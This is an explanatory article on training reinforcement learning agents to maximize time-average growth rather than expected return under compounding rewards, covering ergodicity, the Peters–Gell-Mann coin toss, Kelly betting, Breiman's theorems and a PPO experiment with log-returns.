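# Optimizing time-average growth instead of expected return in reinforcement learning

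## Why the average outcome and one agent's long-run outcome can differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The program is usually trained to maximize the *expected return*, the total reward that a way of acting earns on average over infinitely many runs. This target can be misleading when gains and losses compound, as they do for an investor who reinvests everything, because the average over runs can grow without limit while nearly every run shrinks towards zero. Some researchers have therefore begun to train programs to maximize the *time-average growth rate*, which measures how fast one run grows when it continues indefinitely.

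### The standard objective

The *agent* is the program that learns, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that rates the action. For a robot arm reaching for a target, the reward could be the negative of the remaining distance. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on the observed state, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The *return* is the sum of the rewards collected so far in a run.

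Chance usually plays a part, so the same policy produces a different return on each run. To rank one policy above another, a designer has to boil this spread of returns down to a single number, and the standard textbooks choose the mean. As Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, set out the problem, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[R(T)] = E_π[r(0) + r(1) + … + r(T)],

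where r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step and E_π is the average over infinitely many runs of π. This is the expected return. Another name for it is the *ensemble average*, an ensemble being a large collection of imagined copies of the same system. No algorithm can carry out infinitely many runs, so in practice it estimates the mean from the runs it has.

Whether the mean return is the right measure depends on who experiences the outcome. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*. A driving policy could have a high average return because half of its journeys finish very fast, even though the other half end in a crash. The passenger makes one long journey at a time, and a crash at any point wipes out all the car's earlier gains.

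### A coin toss that grows on average and shrinks in practice

The standard illustration is a betting game from *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014). A player bets all their wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads increases that wealth by 50%, tails reduces it by 40%, and the next toss applies to the new total. The paper starts the player at one dollar; later versions start at 100, which changes only the scale. In reinforcement learning terms, the starting 100 counts as the first reward, each win or loss is a further reward, and the return is the player's current wealth.

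After one toss the player has either 150 or 60, with a mean of 105. The mean grows by 5% every round, so the expected return after T rounds is 100 × 1.05^T. An agent that maximizes expected return will therefore play rather than abstain in every round.

Two rounds are enough to see the trouble. There are four equally likely sequences of tosses:

- heads, heads: 225
- heads, tails: 90
- tails, heads: 90
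- tails, tails: 36

The mean is 110.25, which matches the formula, but only one path in four ends above 100. A player who gets one head and one tail, the most likely result, loses 10%, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over two rounds, that is a loss of about 5% per round (the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949).

In *The infamous coin toss*, Peters attributes the difference to how heads and tails combine. If two players each start with 100 and toss once, one getting heads and the other tails, their results of 150 and 60 add up to 210, an average of 105. If one player gets heads and then tails, the results multiply, and 100 becomes 150 and then 90. The proportion of heads approaches one half over many players or many rounds, but the average across players grows while a single player's wealth declines over time.

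Fewer runs end ahead as the number of tosses grows. To end ahead, a run needs more than 55.7% heads, the share at which gains offset losses. This often happens by luck in a short game, but in a long game the share of heads tends toward 50%. After 100 tosses its standard deviation is 5 percentage points, which puts 55.7% about one standard deviation above the mean. After 1,000 tosses the standard deviation is only 1.6 points, and 55.7% is more than three and a half standard deviations above the mean. The figures below follow from the rules of the game.

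| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Share of runs ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110.25 | 90 | 25% |
| 10 | 163 | 59 | 38% |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^−21 | 0.014% |

The share is 50% after one round, 25% after two and 50% again after three, because two heads out of three are enough to be ahead. It shrinks exponentially only in the long run, although Baumann and colleagues write in their 2026 tutorial that it does so from the 25% of the second round. In their earlier simulation, ten agents staked everything for 1,000 rounds, and all ten finished with almost nothing. This fits the last row of the table, since at odds of about one in 7,000 per run, a winner among ten would have been a surprise.

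The mean of 13,150 after 100 rounds is arithmetically correct, but more than half of it comes from runs with at least 71 heads, and only about one run in 62,000 has that many. Anyone who estimated the mean from a few hundred simulated runs would very probably see none of these rare runs and get a number far too low.

A measure of what happens along one run needs a different kind of average. The time-average growth rate is the growth per step of a single run as its length goes to infinity:

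g = lim (1/T) ln(R(T)/R(0)) as T → ∞.

The logarithm turns the product of all the gains and losses into a sum, which one can then divide by the number of rounds. For the coin toss, half the tosses contribute ln 1.5 and half contribute ln 0.6, so g = ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053. Every run has this growth rate in the end, except for a set of runs with probability zero. The corresponding figure for the mean is ln 1.05 ≈ +0.049. A player who abstains has a growth rate of zero, and the two objectives therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders: expected return favours playing and time-average growth favours staying out. (A third possibility, staking only part of one's wealth, beats both on growth. The best such fraction is the *Kelly stake*.)

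### Additive and multiplicative rewards

The average outcome and one player's long-run outcome differ because each reward depends on the player's current wealth, not because of the coin itself. A variant with fixed sums shows this. Suppose heads pays 50 and tails costs 40 in every round, whatever the player owns, and the player may go into debt. The four outcomes after two rounds are now 200, 110, 110 and 20. Their mean is 110, almost the same as before, but three of the four paths are ahead. After 100 rounds, 86% of the runs are ahead, compared with 14% in the original game.

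Rewards of this kind are *additive* because their size does not depend on what the agent already has. One player gains an average of 5 per round over a long run, and a large group of players gains an average of 5 each in any one round. The bet with the highest expected gain therefore also does best over time. In the original game, rewards are *multiplicative*, meaning proportional to what the agent already has. The average across players then differs from one player's long-run outcome, and the bet with the highest expected gain may not do best over time.

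Peters and Gell-Mann consider multiplicative rewards the more realistic model of wealth. Under additive rewards, a millionaire and a pauper have the same chance of gaining 10,000 dollars, whereas under multiplicative rewards they have the same chance of gaining 1% of their wealth. The additive model is still a fair approximation when the stakes are tiny compared with the player's wealth, as in a friendly game of dice.

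Fluctuations also reduce long-run growth when rewards are multiplicative. For example, three bets can have the same mean gain of 5% a round: a certain 5% gain, a coin flip that gains 10% or nothing, and the coin flip that gains 50% or loses 40%. Over a long run, wealth grows by 5% a round with the first bet and 4.9% with the second, but shrinks by 5.1% with the third. Expected return is the same for all three, so it cannot be used to rank them. With additive rewards, the extra spread would make a run more variable without changing its long-run average gain.

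Peters and Gell-Mann cite a decision-theory textbook by Chernoff and Moses, which advised that a game with a favourable expected value is worth repeating many times because the player's money is bound to increase eventually. This is sound advice for additive bets, but not always for multiplicative ones. In the coin toss, repeating the bet makes a loss almost certain.

The mean does describe what people experience when they belong to a large group that shares its resources, and Peters and Gell-Mann allow that such people can care about the expected value. If a thousand players pooled their money after every toss and divided it equally, about half of them would bring in gains each time, and each member's share would grow by close to 5% a round. A lone player can't use other players' gains to offset losses.

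### What "ergodic" means

The word *ergodic* comes from nineteenth-century statistical mechanics, where physicists asked whether they could replace the average of a quantity over a long time with its average over many copies of a system at a single moment. A process is ergodic if the two averages are equal. For example, if a player tosses a fair coin and scores one point for heads and zero for tails, the scores are ergodic. One player who keeps tossing averages about half a point per toss, and so does a stadium full of players who each toss once.

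Ergodicity is a property of a particular quantity, so the same game can contain both ergodic and non-ergodic quantities. When the player stakes a fixed sum each round, the reward per round is ergodic, but the player's total wealth is not, because it drifts upwards. When the stake is proportional to wealth, the reward per round is not ergodic either, because its typical size changes with wealth. The change in the *logarithm* of wealth is ergodic in this case, because it equals ln 1.5 or ln 0.6 in each round, however much the player has. This is why the growth rate can serve as a training target. A learning algorithm that can only estimate expected values will estimate the long-run growth rate correctly if it receives a quantity whose expected value equals its time average. The exact conditions, and their relation to the older use of "ergodic" in reinforcement learning, require more careful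 definitions.

### From Kelly's gambler to reinforcement learning

Peters and Gell-Mann trace judging a bet by the expected change in wealth to Huygens, and judging it by the expected change in the logarithm of wealth to Laplace, who was correcting Daniel Bernoulli. Bernoulli had interpreted the logarithm psychologically, as a measure of how much less an extra coin matters to the rich.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, also arrived at the logarithm, but from communication theory. He imagined a gambler who bets at even money on tips received over a noisy wire, each right with probability q. If the gambler stakes everything each time, expected capital after N bets is (2q)^N times the starting sum, the highest any stake can achieve, but the first wrong tip leaves the gambler broke. With tips that are right 60% of the time, expected capital grows sixfold after ten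 bets, while the chance of having any money left is 0.6%. (The loss here is total; in the coin toss of Peters and Gell-Mann, wealth only approaches zero.) Kelly therefore maximized the exponential growth rate of capital, which is the same limit as g above except that he took logarithms to base two.

Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to it. He was explicit that this choice had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He contrasted this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week without reinvesting the winnings. That gambler's rewards are additive, so he should maximize his expected gain. Kelly's result concerns a game that never stops, and he granted that in a game with a fixed end, the choice depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke.

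Peters gave the idea its present form by tying it to ergodicity. He presented the coin toss in a public talk in 2011 and worked it out with Gell-Mann in a paper released as a preprint in 2014 and published in a journal in 2016. He returned to it in a 2019 *Nature Physics* article that argued more broadly against using expected values in economics. Peters recalls that in this article, the picture of one line rising by 5% a round and another falling at about the same rate became an emblem of the research programme known as ergodicity economics.

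In 2023, Baumann and colleagues, including Peters, extended this work to reinforcement learning by replacing the gambler with a learning algorithm. Economists had argued over whether people do or should maximize growth, but a designer can choose a machine's objective without first needing a theory of its psychology. In 2026, Baumann and colleagues reviewed three strategies for handling non-ergodic rewards: transforming the return, adding an estimate of the growth rate to the objective, and training on repeated bets. They noted that researchers had so far applied all three only to relatively simple environments.

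## Which reward processes separate the two averages

To check whether a reward process is ergodic, one has to choose when to average over many runs, since that average may differ between step 5 and step 5,000. Compounding is one of several ways the average over runs can differ from the average over time, and it needs a different remedy from the others.

### Strong and asymptotic ergodicity

Fix a policy and let r(t) be the reward at step t. In their paper on non-ergodic reward increments, Baumann and colleagues call the rewards ergodic if, for every step t and with probability one,

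E[r(t)] = lim (1/T) [r(1) + … + r(T)] as T → ∞.

In this *strong* definition, the left side is the average over infinitely many runs at step t, and the right side is the average along one run, the limit of R(T)/T. Because the right side does not depend on t, the expected reward must be the same at every step from the beginning.

Most agents fail this condition because they start in a particular state. Suppose a robot earns 7 points in each step it works and nothing while it charges. After a working step it charges with probability 20%, and after a charging step it goes back to work with probability 50%. If it starts at work, its expected reward is 7 in the first step, 5.6 in the second and 5.18 in the third, and continues to fall towards 5. A single robot also averages 5 points per step over a long run. The *asymptotic* definition requires only that E[r(t)] approach the time average as t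 grows, so this robot satisfies it.

The robot's states form a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. (If the choice of action is still open, the model is a *Markov decision process*, the standard description of an environment in reinforcement learning.) Researchers in the field usually use "ergodicity" to mean a property of the chain, not of the rewards. In an ergodic chain, the effect of the starting state fades over time. A chain with finitely many states is ergodic if it can get from any state to any other and has no fixed rhythm, such as visiting a state only at even-numbered steps. The long-run fraction of steps spent in each state is then the same for every start, and these fractions make up the chain's *stationary distribution*. For the robot, they are 5/7 for working and 2/7 for charging.

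Two theorems connect the chain to the rewards, provided that the rewards depend only on the state:

- If an ergodic chain with finitely many states starts from its stationary distribution, its rewards are ergodic in the strong sense.
- If it starts anywhere else, its rewards are ergodic in the asymptotic sense.

Both proofs find the time average by cutting a long run into cycles, with a new cycle starting each time the chain returns to some chosen state. Since the future depends only on the current state, the cycles are independent and have the same distribution, so the law of large numbers applies to them. The time average is the expected reward per cycle divided by the expected cycle length. For the robot, a cycle that begins with a working step earns 7 points and lasts 1.4 steps on average, so the time average is again 5 points per step.

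The proofs differ in how they handle the average over runs. If the chain starts from the stationary distribution, it keeps that distribution, so the robot's expected reward is 5 at every step. Otherwise, its distribution approaches the stationary one, so the expected reward approaches 5. If the rewards also depend on the action, the same argument works when we treat each state-action pair as one state.

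An ergodic chain is sufficient for ergodic rewards but not necessary. Baumann and colleagues give the example of an agent that stays forever in whichever state it starts in and receives a reward of +1 at every step. The chain is not ergodic because the agent's state always depends on where it started, yet both averages of the reward equal one.

### The fair game of +1 and −1

The same paper gives an example in the opposite direction, an ergodic chain whose rewards are supposedly not ergodic. An agent moves between two states, with a 50% chance of switching at each step, and receives +1 in one state and −1 in the other. The expected reward is zero at every step. Baumann and colleagues argue that the time average does not match this expected value because the variance of the return grows without limit.

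The example is mistaken because it relies on the growing variance of the return R(T), while the definition concerns the average reward R(T)/T. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation is 100 points for the return but only 0.01 points for the average reward. After a million steps, the standard deviations are 1,000 and 0.001 points. By the strong law of large numbers, the average reward tends to zero in nearly every run, as the theorems above predict for an ergodic chain.

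The running total in this game is not ergodic. *A recipe for irreproducible results* (Peters and Werner, 2017) explains the difference by how variances grow. The sum of T independent rewards has a variance proportional to T. Dividing the sum by T divides its variance by T², so the variance of the average shrinks like 1/T. When the running total is averaged over time instead, the sum of its values has a variance proportional to T³. Dividing by T² then leaves a variance proportional to T, so different runs drift further apart. A designer could accidentally create this problem by rewarding an agent at each step for its current wealth instead of the change in its wealth.

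The problem is also hard to notice in a single run. Peters and Werner calculate that for Brownian motion, the continuous version of the running total, the time average changes more slowly as the run goes on, even though its variance across runs keeps rising. They also simulate an experimenter who stops measuring once the average looks stable. Every repetition eventually meets the stopping rule, but each gives a different answer. A flat curve in one run is therefore weak evidence that a second run would level off at the same value.

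### Changing environments and disconnected regions

The two averages can agree even when rewards fail both definitions. Suppose a robot earns 80 points per trip on a delivery route in summer and 60 in winter. The expected reward keeps changing with the seasons, but if the seasons are equally long, every robot on the route averages 70 points per trip over the years, and so does the whole fleet. The theorems do not apply because they assume that the rules of the environment stay the same, but the expected return still describes what one robot will earn.

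More generally, suppose every reward lies between two fixed limits and R(T)/T approaches the same number in almost every run. By the dominated convergence theorem, the expected value of R(T)/T must approach that number too. Every run's average stays within the limits, so a few exceptional runs cannot shift the mean by much. With bounded rewards, the two averages can therefore differ in the long run only if the time average varies from run to run or does not converge.

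Time averages differ from run to run when the environment contains regions that the agent cannot move between. Peters and Werner call this strong ergodicity breaking: the result depends on the region in which the run happens to begin. Suppose a company sends half its delivery robots to a small town and half to a big city, and each robot can use one of three routes:

| Route | Points per trip in the town | Points per trip in the city | Average |
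|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| B | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| C | 75 | 75 | 75 |

If the company must choose one route for all its robots, route C has the highest expected reward, although it isn't the best route in either place. Using the time-average growth rate would not solve this, since the rewards don't compound. The robot lacks information about its location. The reward from one trip on route A shows where it is, and it can then earn 100 points on every later trip. Maximizing expected return over a long run already favours trying route A first and using the result, as long as the policy can use past rewards.

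A permanent change in the environment can have the same effect. If a bridge closes for good in some runs and stays open in others, the runs settle at different averages even though they all start in the same place.

### Compounding rewards

Compounding removes the upper limit on rewards, so rare runs are no longer guaranteed to have little influence on the mean. It also undermines the two theorems. In the coin toss, each reward depends on the player's wealth, so the state has to include wealth. No combination of 50% gains and 40% losses cancels exactly, so wealth never takes the same value twice. The chain therefore never returns to any state, and there are no cycles to average over.

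*Geometric Brownian motion*, a common model of share prices and populations, shows the effect in continuous time. Wealth x follows the equation

dx = x(μ dt + σ dW),

where μ is the average growth rate, σ is the size of the fluctuations and dW is random noise. Mean wealth grows at the rate μ. The logarithm of wealth, however, rises at an average rate of only μ − σ²/2, which is the time-average growth rate of one run. With the values used by Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, the mean grows at 5% per unit of time while a single run shrinks at 5%.

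Peters and Klein then study the average wealth of N runs. If N goes to infinity first, this average grows at the rate μ. If time goes to infinity first, it grows at μ − σ²/2 for any fixed N. Their proof uses the fact that an average cannot exceed its largest member. To beat the lower rate permanently, the richest run would need a lead in log wealth that grows in proportion to time, but random fluctuations in log wealth grow only with the square root of time.

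More runs postpone the decline only slightly. In the simulations, each doubling of the number of runs, N, delayed a clear departure from the true mean by about 2.7 units of time. The number of runs needed to estimate the mean therefore rises exponentially with their length, and a training algorithm with a fixed number of runs will eventually underestimate the mean.

The two averages can differ even when wealth keeps returning to its starting point. *Geometric Brownian Motion under Stochastic Resetting* (2021) adds random resets that return wealth to its initial level. The distribution of wealth across runs then settles into a fixed shape. If the resets come at a rate no higher than μ, however, this distribution has an infinite mean, because a few runs go for a very long time without a reset. Mean wealth therefore still grows without limit, while the long-run growth rate of any fixed number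 of runs is zero. With more frequent resets, the mean is finite and the cycle argument applies again, but the paper still finds visible gaps between sample averages and the true mean.

Baumann and colleagues argue that because even geometric Brownian motion, a linear process, is non-ergodic, one cannot assume ergodicity in the more complicated environments where reinforcement learning is most useful. The warning is fair, but complexity does not cause the problem. A very complicated robot meets the conditions of the theorems if its rewards are bounded and its set of states is finite and connected, while even a simple savings account fails them if its interest rate fluctuates.

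### Multiplicative rewards in Markov chains

The coin toss has the same two factors in every round, but in most environments the possible gains and losses depend on the state. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies this general case. In its model, each state of a Markov chain has a positive factor, and the agent's result is the product of the factors along its path instead of their sum.

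One of the paper's examples is a plant population that is equally likely each year to grow by 30% or shrink by 25%. As in the coin toss, the mean grows, here by 2.5% a year, but the population itself dies out in the long run.

Their central result for a chain that can reach every state from every other concerns the average logarithm of the factors, which is the time-average growth rate:

- If it is negative, the product tends to zero in nearly every run.
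- If it is positive, the product tends to infinity.
- If it is exactly zero, the product either stays within fixed bounds or swings between values near zero and arbitrarily large ones. It stays within bounds only if the factors around every closed loop multiply to one.

The order in which one takes the limit and the expected value matters here too. In another of their chains, each loop multiplies the result by either 2 or 1/3, with equal chances. The expected product after n loops is (7/6)^n, which grows without limit. Taking the limit of each path first, and then the expected value, gives zero, because almost every path converges to zero. This second calculation gets the direction of growth right, but it gives infinity for any two policies that both grow, so ranking them requires the growth rate itself.

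Baier and colleagues also show that maximizing the expected product can require a different action from maximizing its expected logarithm. An agent can choose a certain factor of 4, or enter a state that doubles its result on every visit and has a 40% chance of repeating. The repeating state has the higher expected product, 6, but its expected number of doublings is only 5/3, compared with 2 for the certain factor. The agent leaves after one doubling in 60% of runs, with half of what the safe choice would have given it, and ends up with more than 4 in only 16%. If the agent faced this choice repeatedly and reinvested the proceeds, the risky action would multiply its wealth by about 3.2 per round in the long run, compared with 4 for the safe one.

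Rare paths can dominate the mean even when the compounding soon stops. In one chain, the agent triples its result on each visit to a state that it leaves with probability one half. It makes two visits on average, and half of all runs triple the result only once, yet the expected result is infinite. With additive rewards, a state that the agent eventually leaves for good can add only a finite amount to the expected total.

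Finding the exact sign of the growth rate can be hard because it amounts to comparing two products of very large powers. No one knows whether a computer can always do this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Baier and colleagues prove that telling an expected product of zero from an infinite one is at least as hard as this comparison. They also show that when the agent can choose its actions, a computer can find the best expected product with a polynomial amount of memory. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every run is certain to end in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave.

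### Absorbing failure

Some absorbing states are disasters, such as death in Russian roulette, which Baumann and colleagues use as an illustration. If many people play one round each, one in six dies, but one person who keeps playing will certainly die. This comparison changes the number of rounds as well as the number of players. If everyone in the large group plays ten rounds, only 16% survive. That share goes to zero as the rounds continue, so the average over players matches the long-run outcome for a single player.

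Suppose a delivery robot is being trained to choose between two routes. The safe route earns 80 points a trip. The fast route earns 89 points on average, counting the points lost in crashes, but each trip has a 1% chance of destroying the robot. An agent that maximizes expected reward on each trip takes the fast route. Over a long run, nearly every robot on that route is eventually destroyed, and its average reward per trip falls to zero.

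The expected return over many trips already reflects this, provided that a crash ends all further income. The robot is still intact for trip t with probability 0.99^(t−1), so the expected total after n trips is

89 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99^(n−1)) = 8,900 × (1 − 0.99^n).

| Trips | Expected total, fast route | Total, safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89 | 80 |
| 22 | 1,765 | 1,760 |
| 23 | 1,837 | 1,840 |
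| 100 | 5,642 | 8,000 |

The safe route overtakes the fast one at the 23rd trip. The fast route's expected total never exceeds 8,900 points, while the safe route's has no limit. An agent that can switch routes and maximizes its expected total would take the safe route until 11 trips remained, then switch to the fast one because it would have little future reward left to lose. Many algorithms *discount* future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below one. With discounting, the safe route is still better whenever γ is above about 0.92.

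Expected return can therefore handle absorbing failure when rewards are additive and the agent looks far enough ahead. In the cart-pole benchmark, for example, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and the episode ends when the pole drops. Baumann and colleagues describe the rewards as non-ergodic because the episode can end this way, but expected return fully accounts for the rewards the agent misses after the pole drops.

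Looking further ahead does not help when rewards compound. In the coin toss, it only makes playing look more advantageous. Kelly's gambler, who stakes everything on each tip, faces both compounding and absorbing failure. His expected wealth keeps rising even as his chance of having any money left shrinks towards zero.

### Why average-reward reinforcement learning does not solve the coin toss

An established branch of the field, *average-reward reinforcement learning*, already looks at the long run. It maximizes

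lim (1/T) E[R(T)] as T → ∞,

the expected reward per step over an endless run. This looks very much like a time average, and for the delivery robot it gives the right answer, with 80 points a trip for the safe route and zero for the fast one. (It is less useful if failure is unavoidable. A route with a 1% risk of destruction and one with a 10% risk both average zero in the end, although the first lets the robot live ten times as long on average. The ordinary expected total does tell them apart.)

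Average-reward methods differ from a true time average because of the E in the formula. As Baumann and colleagues point out, these methods take the expected value first and then let time go to infinity. The order makes no difference if the rewards are ergodic, but it changes the answer in the coin toss. For a player who stakes a fraction F of their wealth each round, the expected return is 100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T. This grows exponentially for every stake above zero, so the criterion is infinite even after dividing by T and cannot distinguish a cautious stake from a ruinous one. At any fixed horizon, it is highest for a player who stakes everything, even though R(T)/T tends to zero in a single run with that stake.

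The same methods would work if the reward were the change in the logarithm of wealth, which is ergodic in this game.

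## Training on changes in the logarithm of wealth

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize long-run growth if its reward is the change in the logarithm of wealth, known as the *log-return*. If the agent can choose how much to bet on the coin toss, we can easily work out what it should learn.

### Growth at different stakes

In the version of the game that Baumann and colleagues used for their experiments, the agent stakes a fraction F of its wealth in every round, with F anywhere between 0 and 1. Heads multiplies its wealth by 1 + 0.5F and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4F. The time-average growth rate is therefore

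g(F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5F) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4F) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²).

The term 0.1F comes from the favourable odds, and 0.2F² is the loss from fluctuations. Doubling the stake doubles the first term but quadruples the second. The difference between them peaks where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4F, equals zero, which gives a Kelly stake of F = 0.25. At F = 0.5 the two terms cancel and wealth stops growing, and at higher stakes it shrinks. Expected wealth, 100 × (1 + 0.05F)^T, keeps rising with the stake up to F = 1.

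The figures below follow from these formulas, for a player who starts with 100 and plays 1,000 rounds.

| Stake F | Growth per round | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Share of runs ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | +0.40% | 14,700 | 5,370 | 99.8% |
| 0.25 | +0.62% | 25 million | 49,800 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 5.3 × 10^12 | 100 | 49% |
| 1.00 | −5.1% | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^−21 | 0.014% |

Slightly more runs end with a profit at a stake of 0.10 than at the Kelly stake, although median wealth is only about a ninth as high. Maximizing growth is therefore different from maximizing the chance of a profit by a given date.

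### Why existing algorithms can use log-returns

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the *Bellman recursion*, which defines the value of a state s as the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state s′ that follows:

V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)].

This works because the return is a sum. An algorithm can split off the next reward and treat the rest as another problem of the same form. Compounding wealth does not have this form, but its logarithm does:

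ln R(T) − ln R(0) = [ln R(1) − ln R(0)] + … + [ln R(T) − ln R(T−1)].

Each bracket is one log-return. If the designer uses these as the rewards, the recursion applies unchanged, and an algorithm that maximizes the expected sum of rewards maximizes expected log wealth.

Log-returns also make the coin toss much easier to learn. Plain rewards can be extremely large or close to zero, whereas log-returns always lie between −0.51 and 0.41. Since the current stake has no effect on later log-returns, every round is the same one-round problem, and the discount factor doesn't affect the best stake. When actions have lasting effects, discounting gives early growth more weight than later growth, so the discounted sum only approximates the long-run growth rate.

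The designer has to take the logarithm of the agent's whole wealth, rather than calculate a log-return for each asset and average these, weighted by the share of wealth in each. Cash has a log-return of zero and the coin toss averages −0.053, so the weighted average for a stake of 0.25 would be −0.013, although that stake makes wealth grow by 0.6% a round. An agent trained on this score would never bet, because the score leaves out the benefit of holding some wealth back.

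### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly compared gamblers who each stake a fixed fraction of their capital on every bet. He showed that the gambler with the growth-maximizing fraction will, with probability one, get ahead of any other and stay ahead if the bets are independent, the odds stay the same, and the game never ends. This happens because the gap between two gamblers' log wealth eventually outgrows random fluctuations. In his even-money game, where a tip is right with probability q, the growth-maximizing fraction is 2q − 1, or 20% of capital when tips are right 60% of the time. Kelly also required that gamblers can reinvest their profits and vary the size of their bets. He left open whether a gambler who changed the fraction from bet to bet could do better.

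In 1961, Breiman answered this in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* for an independently repeated game with finitely many outcomes. The player can divide money into arbitrarily small amounts and can base each stake on all earlier results. Breiman calls a game favourable if some strategy makes wealth grow without limit with probability one, which is possible exactly when the highest expected log-return is positive. To achieve this maximum in every round, the player bets the same fractions of wealth each time, as Kelly's gambler does.

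Breiman proved that in a favourable game, as the target wealth grows, no strategy reaches it in fewer rounds on average than the log-optimal one. For a target of any size, another strategy can be faster on average by at most a fixed number of rounds, which is the same for all targets and strategies. The theorem assumes that the possible log-returns are not all multiples of a single number, and the coin toss meets this condition. Multiplying wealth by 100 takes about 750 tosses on average with a stake of 0.25, compared with about 1,160 with a stake of 0.10. With a stake of 0.5, a player will eventually reach the target, but the expected waiting time is infinite.

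Breiman's other main results compare the size of the fortunes and hold even if the game is unfavourable. For a rival who never risks losing everything, the outcome depends on how far the rival's expected log-return falls short of the maximum in each round, summed over all rounds. If this total is infinite, the ratio of the log-optimal player's fortune to the rival's grows without limit. If it is finite, the rival's fortune stays within a constant factor of the log-optimal player's.

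If both players start with the same wealth, the ratio of the rival's wealth to the log-optimal player's also converges to a finite limit, whose expected value is at most one. In the coin toss, a rival who stakes everything has 1.5/1.125 = 1.33 times the Kelly player's wealth after heads and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 times after tails. The average ratio is one after any number of rounds, even though the ratio tends to zero in nearly every run. *Optimal strategies for repeated games* (1981) extends the bound of one to bets whose outcomes can take any values, as long as they have an expected value.

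The Kelly stake is not necessarily best over a fixed number of rounds. Breiman finds that the strategy most likely to reach a given sum within n even-money tosses varies the bet with current wealth and the number of tosses left. He still considers the log-optimal strategy a good approximation when n is large.

The rounds need not be independent. Algoet and Cover show that a stock market investor need only maximize the expected log-return of the next period, given everything known so far. This rule assumes that today's investment does not affect tomorrow's opportunities. If trading is costly, for example, the investor's current holdings affect the cost of switching to better ones later. An agent then has to weigh the next log-return against future ones, which is what the Bellman recursion does.

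### The coin toss with PPO

Baumann and colleagues tested log-returns with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much a policy changes at each update. They used a public implementation with its settings unchanged, and trained one agent on the change in wealth and another on the change in log wealth. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 steps, starting from a wealth of 100.

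| Reward in training | Test runs | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 100 | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in wealth | 1,000,000 | not reported | about 48,010 |
| Change in log wealth | 100 | 5,645 | 15,883 |

In a typical run, the agent trained on log-returns multiplied its wealth by 56, while the agent trained on plain rewards was effectively ruined. The plain-reward agent also had the lower mean over 100 runs, even though it was trained to maximize the mean. Baumann and colleagues explain that its 100,000 training episodes included a few enormous wins, but that 100 test runs were too few to include another. They therefore ran its policy a million times and obtained a higher mean than the log-return agent's.

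The agent trained on log-returns did not find the Kelly stake, however. A constant stake of 0.25 has a median of about 49,800, nearly nine times the reported one. The reported median fits a constant stake of either 0.10 or 0.40, which grow equally fast. The mean settles which is closer: a stake of 0.10 gives an expected wealth of about 15,000, in line with the experiment, while 100 runs with a stake of 0.40 would typically average in the millions. The agent evidently learned to underbet. (Its stake may have varied somewhat during a run, so 0.10 is only an equivalent.)

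Underbetting is a likely mistake in this game because the reward for betting correctly is hard to detect. With the Kelly stake, the log-return averages 0.006 per toss with a standard deviation of 0.11, so an agent needs about 1,300 tosses before the average is two standard errors above zero. Half the Kelly stake already gives three quarters of the maximum growth, so the agent gains little by betting more. Baumann and colleagues report that in some training runs the agent got stuck at a stake of zero. It then keeps its starting wealth of 100, which is still far better than the typical result with plain rewards.

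The agent trained on plain rewards did badly even on expected wealth, which it was trained to maximize. Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds is 25 million with a constant Kelly stake and 1.5 × 10^23 with a full stake. The agent's mean of 48,010 is far below the maximum, unless a million runs missed rarer and larger wins. The agent also does not seem to have bet a fixed fraction of its wealth. A constant stake of about 0.69 would reproduce its median, but a million runs at that stake would typically average in the billions.

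The experiment therefore tests more than the difference between the two objectives. Part of the advantage of log-returns may come from giving PPO manageably sized rewards, and a baseline that came close to maximizing expected wealth would have had a far lower median than 0.00025. Baumann and colleagues report that the size of the effect varies between training runs while its direction stays the same, and the published figures describe one trained policy for each reward.

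### Earlier work on trading and compound returns

Researchers in finance were training agents on compounding wealth long before anyone described the problem in terms of ergodicity. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trading* (1998), Moody and Saffell distinguished between additive profits, from trading a fixed number of shares, and multiplicative profits, from investing a fixed fraction of accumulated wealth. They listed wealth as a possible objective but trained their agents on a version of the *Sharpe ratio*, which is an investment's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns. They tested the agents on American data from 1970 to 1994, switching between shares and treasury bills. Their preferred method achieved a Sharpe ratio of 0.83, compared with 0.63 for Q-learning and 0.34 for holding shares. *Performance functions and reinforcement learning for trading systems and portfolios*,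 published by Moody and colleagues the same year, found that training on this version of the Sharpe ratio gave more consistent results than maximizing profit.

The Sharpe ratio penalizes fluctuations, but an agent cannot use it to choose how much to stake. In the coin toss, staking a fraction F of wealth gives a mean gain of 5% × F and a standard deviation of 45% × F, so the ratio is 0.11 whether the player stakes a tenth of their wealth or all of it.

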